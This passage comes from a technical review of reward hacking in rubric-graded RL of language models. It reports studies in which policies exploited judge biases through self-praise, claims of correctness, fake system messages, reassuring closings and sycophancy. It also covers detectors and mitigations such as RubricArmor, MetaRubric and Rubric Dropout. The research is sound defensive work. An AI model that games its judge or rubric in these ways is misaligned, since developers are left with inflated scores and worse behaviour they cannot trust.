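| So easy that every reply passed from the start | 47 and 51 |
| Hard enough to leave room for steady improvement | 58 and 77 |

When all the replies in a group earn the same task score, GRPO can reinforce only differences in the bonus. A lone "{" replaces the answer, but the word "silver" can be added to a good reply as easily as to a bad one. A judge's bias toward compliments is more like the "silver" bonus, because a good reply can also include a compliment. In conversation, easy prompts, where every reply does well, may therefore be as risky as impossible ones, where every reply fails.

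Rubric training can reach this point. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which all eight replies received full rubric credit in 41% of groups after 600 steps.

### How well the timing can be predicted

In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time until the policy exploited it. By then, the policy had received between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards for each pattern, and it reaches that many sooner when exposure is higher. By the formula they fitted to these runs, the policy in the invented example would start exploiting the claim of correctness at about step 120, with a 90% range from 64 to 222. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation came within the formula's predicted range but about a third earlier than its central estimate.

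No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs, but that figure depends on the training setup. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus for the word "Tuesday", which it had used in only 0.16% of stories. With 128 replies per step, that is about 0.2 rewards per step, yet the word appeared in 48% of stories after 100 steps. The learning rate was a hundred times the one Lyu and colleagues used, which may explain why such a rare word spread so quickly.

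The training setup also matters in coding tasks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 runs and found that policies that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach widespread cheating sooner. The learning rate, the order of the prompts, the number of replies per prompt and chance all affected the timing. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical onset for new setups with an average error of 11%. Training on easy tasks first seemed to make cheating start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard tasks late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the cheating ones.

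Propensity is also hard to measure for very rare patterns. A sample of 4,000 replies can easily miss a pattern that occurs less than once in 1,300. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests an indirect way to estimate the rate of coding exploits. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to cheating, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were between several hundred and 100,000 times too low because the method missed most exploits, which followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common better than their level did, although this experiment used imitation training, not reinforcement learning.

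Exposure predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, another pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most replies in a group use the same pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can have a positive advantage. In the invented example, the fake system message could eventually replace the claim of correctness if the policy still occasionally wrote such messages.

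### From maths answers to conversation

These results may not carry over fully to dialogue. The judges in the exposure experiments only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one, and the researchers knew all 14 patterns in advance. A chat judge usually has no correct answer to use and often gives partial credit. Many features that might sway it, such as compliments and long lists, are already common in the policy's replies, so the policy does not have to find them by chance. A natural counterpart to exposure in dialogue would be a feature's frequency times the average number of undeserved points it earns, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

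Some of the same tricks do turn up in open-ended tasks. *OPD Before RL* reports policies that earned high rubric scores by claiming that their replies were correct or met the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier study in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own replies to fool rubric judges.

### Adding a known bias to a clean judge

In ordinary rubric training, it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit a bias, because nobody knows the true quality of each reply and the judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, therefore built a training environment with a single known bias. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two copies of Qwen3.5-27B as judges. One scores the reply against the rubric, and the other checks whether the reply contains a chosen feature:

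reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The clean score has its own biases, but it was reasonably close to human marks. On a sample of replies that two of the researchers marked by hand, it differed from their marks by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested four biases: rewards for particular words or phrases (such as "empower" or "feel free to ask"), for a reassuring closing, for praise of the reply itself, and for a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions from HealthBench, for a total of eight runs.

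To date the onset of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues track the average bonus per reply and the share of replies with a reward of at least 0.99 that contain the feature. The onset is the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. Since no threshold is obviously right, they try 12 combinations, pairing an average bonus of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a share of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They take the most common result as the onset and report the earliest and latest as a range.

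An average bonus of 0.10 means a fifth of all replies contain the feature. Onset marks when the feature becomes common, which may be before or after quality starts to fall, because the definition does not require a drop in the clean score.

| Bias and task | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring closing, health | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Particular phrase, health | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
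| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The policy did not exploit the bias in the two remaining runs, which rewarded a reassuring closing in the instruction tasks and a three-part format in the health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote such text too rarely in those tasks. That would fit the idea of exposure, but they did not test this explanation with longer runs.

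### How soon a bias is found and how fast it spreads

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean how soon a policy finds a bias. They relate it to the odds ratio in the table, which they calculated from the first 60 steps, before any onset. The ratio is the odds that a good reply (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor reply does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. If 20% of poor replies contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means about 12% of good replies do.

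The policy found biases sooner when the favoured feature was about as common in good replies as in poor ones. Self-praise was more typical of poor replies, and the policy took at least four times as long to exploit the bias towards it as the biases towards particular words or a reassuring closing. Training that reinforces good replies also reinforces whatever else they contain. A feature of poor replies also gets a bonus, but the replies that contain it tend to have lower clean scores. If this holds for chat, a judge's bias towards reassuring closings will affect training early, because many good replies have them.

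Six runs are too few to separate this effect from that of how often the policy initially used each feature. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also made the onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for the health phrase and from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part format.

"Exploitability" is how fast the feature spreads after the onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's use grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The three-part format was slower, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of replies, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95–100%. A policy plausibly takes longer to exploit a bias towards a feature it produces less reliably when asked, but the evidence is one slow run.

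### The loss on benchmarks

Every policy that exploited a bias did worse on its own kind of task than a policy trained on the clean score alone:

| Training reward | IFBench, after instruction training | HealthBench, after health training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words or phrases | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a reassuring closing | – | 43.2 |
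| Bonus for a three-part format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The policy took longest to find the self-praise bias, but it did the most damage. The biases toward the phrase and the reassuring closing only removed most of the health policy's improvement. A developer could easily mistake this loss for the result of a weak training method.

ArenaHard, a general chat benchmark, could have hidden the problem. The instruction policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may also reward the same features.

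### Finding the onset in training logs

A developer has no clean score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the onset from an ordinary training log. Their detector, RHDA, is given the prompts, replies, rubrics and total reward at each step, but not the bonus. It compares early replies with late ones and proposes a feature the policy might be exploiting. It then writes code to count how often that feature occurs and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

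The researchers ran the detector on the six logs that contained reward hacking and compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and a simpler monitor that checked 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time.

| Detector | Average error in steps | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 45 | 0 | $1.54 |
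| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 46 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor | 72 (in the runs it detected) | 3 | $0.003 |

The comparison with Claude Code on the same Qwen model suggests that RHDA's procedure itself helps. The simple monitor probably missed half the runs because a friendly closing looks harmless in any single reply. It becomes suspicious only when nearly every reply has one and earlier replies did not. Comparing only the beginning and end of a run can also misdate the onset. A development version of RHDA with another model did this in one run and put the onset at step 631, the last step it looked at, instead of step 116.

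The test does not show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm, because all six logs contained reward hacking. RHDA also worked on complete logs after training had ended, so its accuracy as an early warning remains unknown. Even when it dated the onset well, it did not always identify the cause. In the run that rewarded reassuring closings, a version of RHDA that used Qwen3.5-397B was only 15 steps late, but it gave growing verbosity as the cause. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might have penalised long replies and left the bonus for reassuring closings in place.

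## What reduces exploitation of the judge

Diagnosing exploitation after a run helps only later runs, so several groups have tried to make the reward harder to exploit from the start. Besides using stronger judges, bans on self-praise, length penalties and exposure audits, they have repaired rubrics before training, restricted what the judge sees, and varied the criteria during training.

### Attacking a rubric before training

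Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for a rubric's loopholes before a policy can find them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model has written from the user's question alone, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names its defect.
2. The training judge grades the answer.
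3. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that cannot see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric as little as possible so that the answer loses credit.
5. A reviewer checks that the new rubric catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Suppose the rubric for the woman who blamed her microwave oven for her father's cancer requires only that the reply acknowledge her grief and tell her not to blame herself. The reply "You couldn't have known what the microwave would do" could meet both criteria while implying that the microwave caused the cancer. A repair would also require the reply to say that microwave ovens do not cause cancer.

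Across nine sets of paired replies with a known preference, rubrics written directly from the question picked the better reply 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. For ordinary chat, the figures were 64.4% and 68.5%. Most of the overall gain depended on the attacker writing out a flawed answer. When it only described possible defects, overall accuracy was 71.7%.

The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 real chatbot queries, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' replies with those of a reference model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

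| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written directly from the question | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

RubricArmor did best after the correction for reply length, but more than half of its improvement disappeared, so longer replies probably account for much of its higher win rate. On HealthBench's hardest questions, its policies had the best communication scores for all three models but the best accuracy score for only one.

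The extra work is done once, before training. For more than half of the queries, the process stopped early because three successive rounds brought no accepted change. A weakness is that one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, played every role except the training judge, so if it treats a false claim as true, it will not confirm that claim as a defect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also did not track reward hacking during training, so their evidence that the repairs prevent it is indirect.

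### Making the judge find evidence

Yu and colleagues give the judge less discretion. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model copies the value from the reply, and a program compares it with the correct value. They hide the correct value from the model so that it cannot copy that instead. Their tasks are questions about images, and they also hide the image, because the model might work out the answer from it and attribute that answer to the reply. For the remaining criteria, a judge sees a reference text but not the image, and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

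To test these precautions, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad replies, 250 of each kind, and counted how often the system gave undeserved credit:

| Setup | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge | Accuracy on ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Model sees the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 94.9% |
| Model sees the correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
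| No program check | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary replies was almost the same in every setup, so standard validation would have shown no benefit from the precautions. They helped only with the kinds of reply that a policy might learn to write, and 18% of the deliberate attacks still succeeded.

The program also normalises each criterion separately before adding up the scores. If every reply in a group passes a threshold, the program stretches their scores over the range from 0.5 to 1, so two scores of 0.91 and 0.99 become 0.5 and 1. If every reply fails, it uses the range from 0 to 0.5. A veto gives a reply no reward if it fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

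On 15 visual benchmarks, the policy averaged 73.5 before training, 76.4–77.4 when trained only on whether its final answer was right, and 77.7–78.2 with the full method. These gains are modest, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the precautions.

For criteria that need a judge, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested in *MetaRubric* whether credit depends on what the reply contains. They took 1,000 replies that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The judge gives credit to a reply that only mentions that guidelines differ between regions.

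MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores on each criterion, and the lowest one counts:

- whether the reply meets the criterion
- whether it contains the required information or action
- whether evidence supports it

A reply with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 therefore earns 0.1. The judge also rates how well evidence supports the reply's claims as a whole, and the total reward cannot exceed that rating. This cap can penalise a false claim that no criterion covers. Irrelevance, incoherence or padding can halve the reward.

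The same judge could still be too generous with all of these scores, so a small separate model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the reply, and the reward rises with the number it gets right. In medical tests, removing the evidence checks lowered the scores of two 4-billion-parameter policies by 1.2 and 2.6 points.

### Hiding criteria at random

A shortcut that satisfies a criterion such as "well organised" earns a reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward less reliable by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step. At least three criteria remain, and all 16 replies to a prompt are scored on the same ones, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

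The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded replies to medical and scientific questions from outside the training set. The study uses three measures:

- The gold score is the score from Claude.
- The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's.
- The overclaimed share is the percentage of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credits and Claude rejects.

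Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not produce that growth, although Claude's errors might also change as the replies change. In the table below, "late" means the average over steps 400–600.

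| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best gold score | Late gold score | Late overclaimed share | Science: best gold score | Late gold score | Late overclaimed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy trained with half the criteria hidden lost 16 points from its peak by step 600. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a higher score than training with dropout to the end. Finding that point requires regular checks by a stronger judge, and the one used here cost 20 times as much per token.

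The medical gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of their dropout settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden. Its late gold score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The evidence for gains in science is stronger, because both levels of dropout helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

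Dropout may work by making gains from a single criterion less dependable, though Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established cause. Suppose one reply leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both replies lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its entire lead half the time and the second only one time in 16.

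Hiding criteria at random is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria repeat one requirement, hiding each half the time removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout, a version of the method, groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the setting with repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

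For chat, hiding criteria about accuracy seems risky. In the antibiotics example, reply C is kind and complete but contains a false claim. Whenever the criterion about false claims is hidden, C meets every remaining criterion and gets the highest reward, even from a perfect judge. Exempting such criteria from dropout would avoid this. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. Dropout also does not add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

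### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can become too easy to satisfy. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the reward from fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s out of 100 within about 25 steps and then barely distinguished better attempts from worse ones. Fixed rubrics also miss faults that appear only during training, such as replies that praise themselves.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) look for such faults by comparing the current policy's replies with those of an earlier version. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of replies and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the original rubric for that update. In one example, the prompt is about how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit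 only for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A reply that mentions this but adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid gets full marks until a comparison shows that the fact is padding.

One paper proves that missing criteria can distort an update only in proportion to their total weight, assuming that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the judge grades them correctly. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on general and scientific prompts, all with human-written rubrics. Adding criteria improved results by up to 8% over the original rubrics alone, including on science questions with known answers.

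Comparing replies cannot reveal a fault they share. If the current and earlier policies both flatter the user, o3-mini has no difference to turn into a criterion. Comparing against the original model should help with faults that developed gradually, but Rezaei and colleagues found that comparing against the policy from the previous step worked about as well.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to an assistant that searches the web and cites its sources. It selects the criteria that best separate the replies in the current batch, according to *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This keeps the reward informative, but a criterion such as "uses bullet points" can separate replies without measuring their quality.

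*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses this problem by training the model that writes the rubrics. The writer reads all the candidate replies to a prompt and produces weighted yes/no criteria. It earns a reward for criteria that divide the replies, with the highest reward for an even split:

reward for separation = Σ wₖvₖ(1 − vₖ) / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k and vₖ is the share of replies that meet it. Reversing every verdict would leave this reward unchanged, so by itself it could favour a rubric that ranks the worse replies higher. A second reward therefore depends on whether the same criteria rank a separate list of replies in the known order. The writer does not see that list, which makes it harder to write criteria that fit only those replies.

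With an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer, this method trained better policies than either a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter writer. In WeChat Search's test with real users, a model trained this way increased searches, time spent and positive user actions compared with the previous model. It now answers tens of millions of requests a day. But these measures do not show whether the answers were correct or merely agreeable.

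### Whether the rubric has to keep changing

AMARIS, a method by Wu and colleagues, keeps a record of what went wrong earlier in training. A language model checks each reply for signs of reward hacking, including sycophancy and needless refusals, and assesses whether the rubric encouraged it. Another model combines these assessments with relevant records from earlier steps, then adds, deletes, rewrites or reweights the rubric's criteria.

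These records improved scores on HealthBench. With one rubric shared by all prompts, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 33.7 when the rubric stayed fixed, 33.9 when it changed without any memory of earlier steps, and 35.5 with AMARIS. But training a new policy from scratch with the final AMARIS rubric held fixed also gave 35.5. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the fixed final rubric gave 40.9 and the changing one 41.2. Nearly all the benefit in these tests came from finding a better rubric.

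Fan and Yoon found that revising rubrics during training worked better than using the final rubrics from the start. Their method, MetaRubric, revises its criteria and their weights at intervals. It raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on HealthBench's hard questions from 8.8 to 13.0, while ordinary GRPO reached 10.6 and training with the final rubrics from the start reached only 9.0. Criteria refined for a trained policy may be less useful to an untrained one, but each result comes from a single training run.

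Changing the training algorithm instead of the rubrics might give much of MetaRubric's advantage over ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.3 in the same test. On PubMedQA, which has known answers, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 70.0 with GRPO, 76.6 with DAPO (another variant) and 76.8 with MetaRubric.

Rubrics that change during training require more computation than dropout. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports 32 calls to an outside model per training step with fixed rubrics, 40 with online elicitation and about 80 with its own method, which trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. AMARIS uses about 2.7 million additional tokens per step. Running its analysis in the background, rather than making training wait for it, reduced the added training time from 92% to about 5% but did not reduce token use.

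### Keeping a changing rubric on course

A rubric that adapts to the policy may gradually stop measuring what its developers wanted. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops in which the policy influences the rubric and the rubric reinforces the policy. For example, if every reply to a grieving user corrects the user's false belief, the criterion that rewards this correction no longer distinguishes between replies, so an automatic editor might delete it. The rubric would then not penalise the policy if it later stopped making the correction.

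The reward curve may not reveal the problem, because the rubric changes along with the policy. A falling reward could mean worse replies or stricter criteria. *HarnessRL* (2026) separates these effects by scoring the same recorded replies with the old and new rubrics. Rubric edits can also reverse direction. In one *HarnessRL* run, the editor restored two chemistry criteria at step 260, then cut their weights at step 280.

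MetaRubric has the most explicit protection against drift. A revision may clarify a criterion, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", but it may not change the original requirement. A revision must also bring the judge's verdicts closer to those of a panel of models on held-out replies. The program may increase the weights of criteria that the policy often fails, but a minor criterion can never outweigh a comparable essential one. But these rules also prevent revisions from adding a requirement the developers forgot.

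Another check is to keep the original rubric for testing. When *DRACO* did this, a policy trained on changing rubrics scored 91.3% on the original ones, close to the roughly 95% for policies trained directly on the originals. To test a particular rubric revision, *RARE* (2026) trained two copies of the same policy for 20 steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The new rubric led to higher scores for all three styles of video task.

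Shan and Shao also propose regularly grading a fixed set of replies and measuring how much the scores have changed:

drift = 1 − correlation between current and original scores

A rise in the measure should prompt a human review. Its proposers have not tested it, and it would not distinguish harmful drift from a deliberate improvement to the rubric.

### What the tests cover

The studies differ in how close their tasks are to chat and in whether their results rest entirely on the verdict of another model:

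| Method | Tasks | Evidence on trained policies besides a model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | General chat queries | None |
| Robust Rubric Rewards | Questions about images | Known answers |
| Rubric Dropout | Medicine and science | None |
| Online elicitation | General and scientific questions | Known answers in maths and science |
| DynamicRubric | Open-ended questions and web search | Known answers; behaviour of real users |
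| AMARIS | Science, medicine, instructions and creative writing | Known answers in science; program checks of instructions |
| MetaRubric | Medicine, including images | Known answers on PubMedQA |

RubricArmor and online elicitation come closest to ordinary chat, but neither rewarded a policy for a whole conversation. Tests with known answers do not depend on a judge's opinion, but a policy can improve on science questions and still give in to a user who insists on something false.

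Several methods address false replies as well as padded ones. RubricArmor's attacker can write a falsehood that the rubric misses, program checks catch wrong values, and MetaRubric limits the reward for unsupported claims. Rubric Dropout helps with accuracy only as far as the rubric already covers it. The evidence on sycophancy is much weaker, because although AMARIS includes a check for sycophancy during training, none of these studies tested whether the policies it trained became less sycophantic.

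MetaRubric's training data suggest how a reward could target sycophancy. Fan and Yoon pair each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, is different, and adjust the rubric to match. A chat version could pair two messages that are identical except that one user holds a true belief and the other a false one. A policy that agreed with both users, or contradicted both, would lose credit on one of the two messages.
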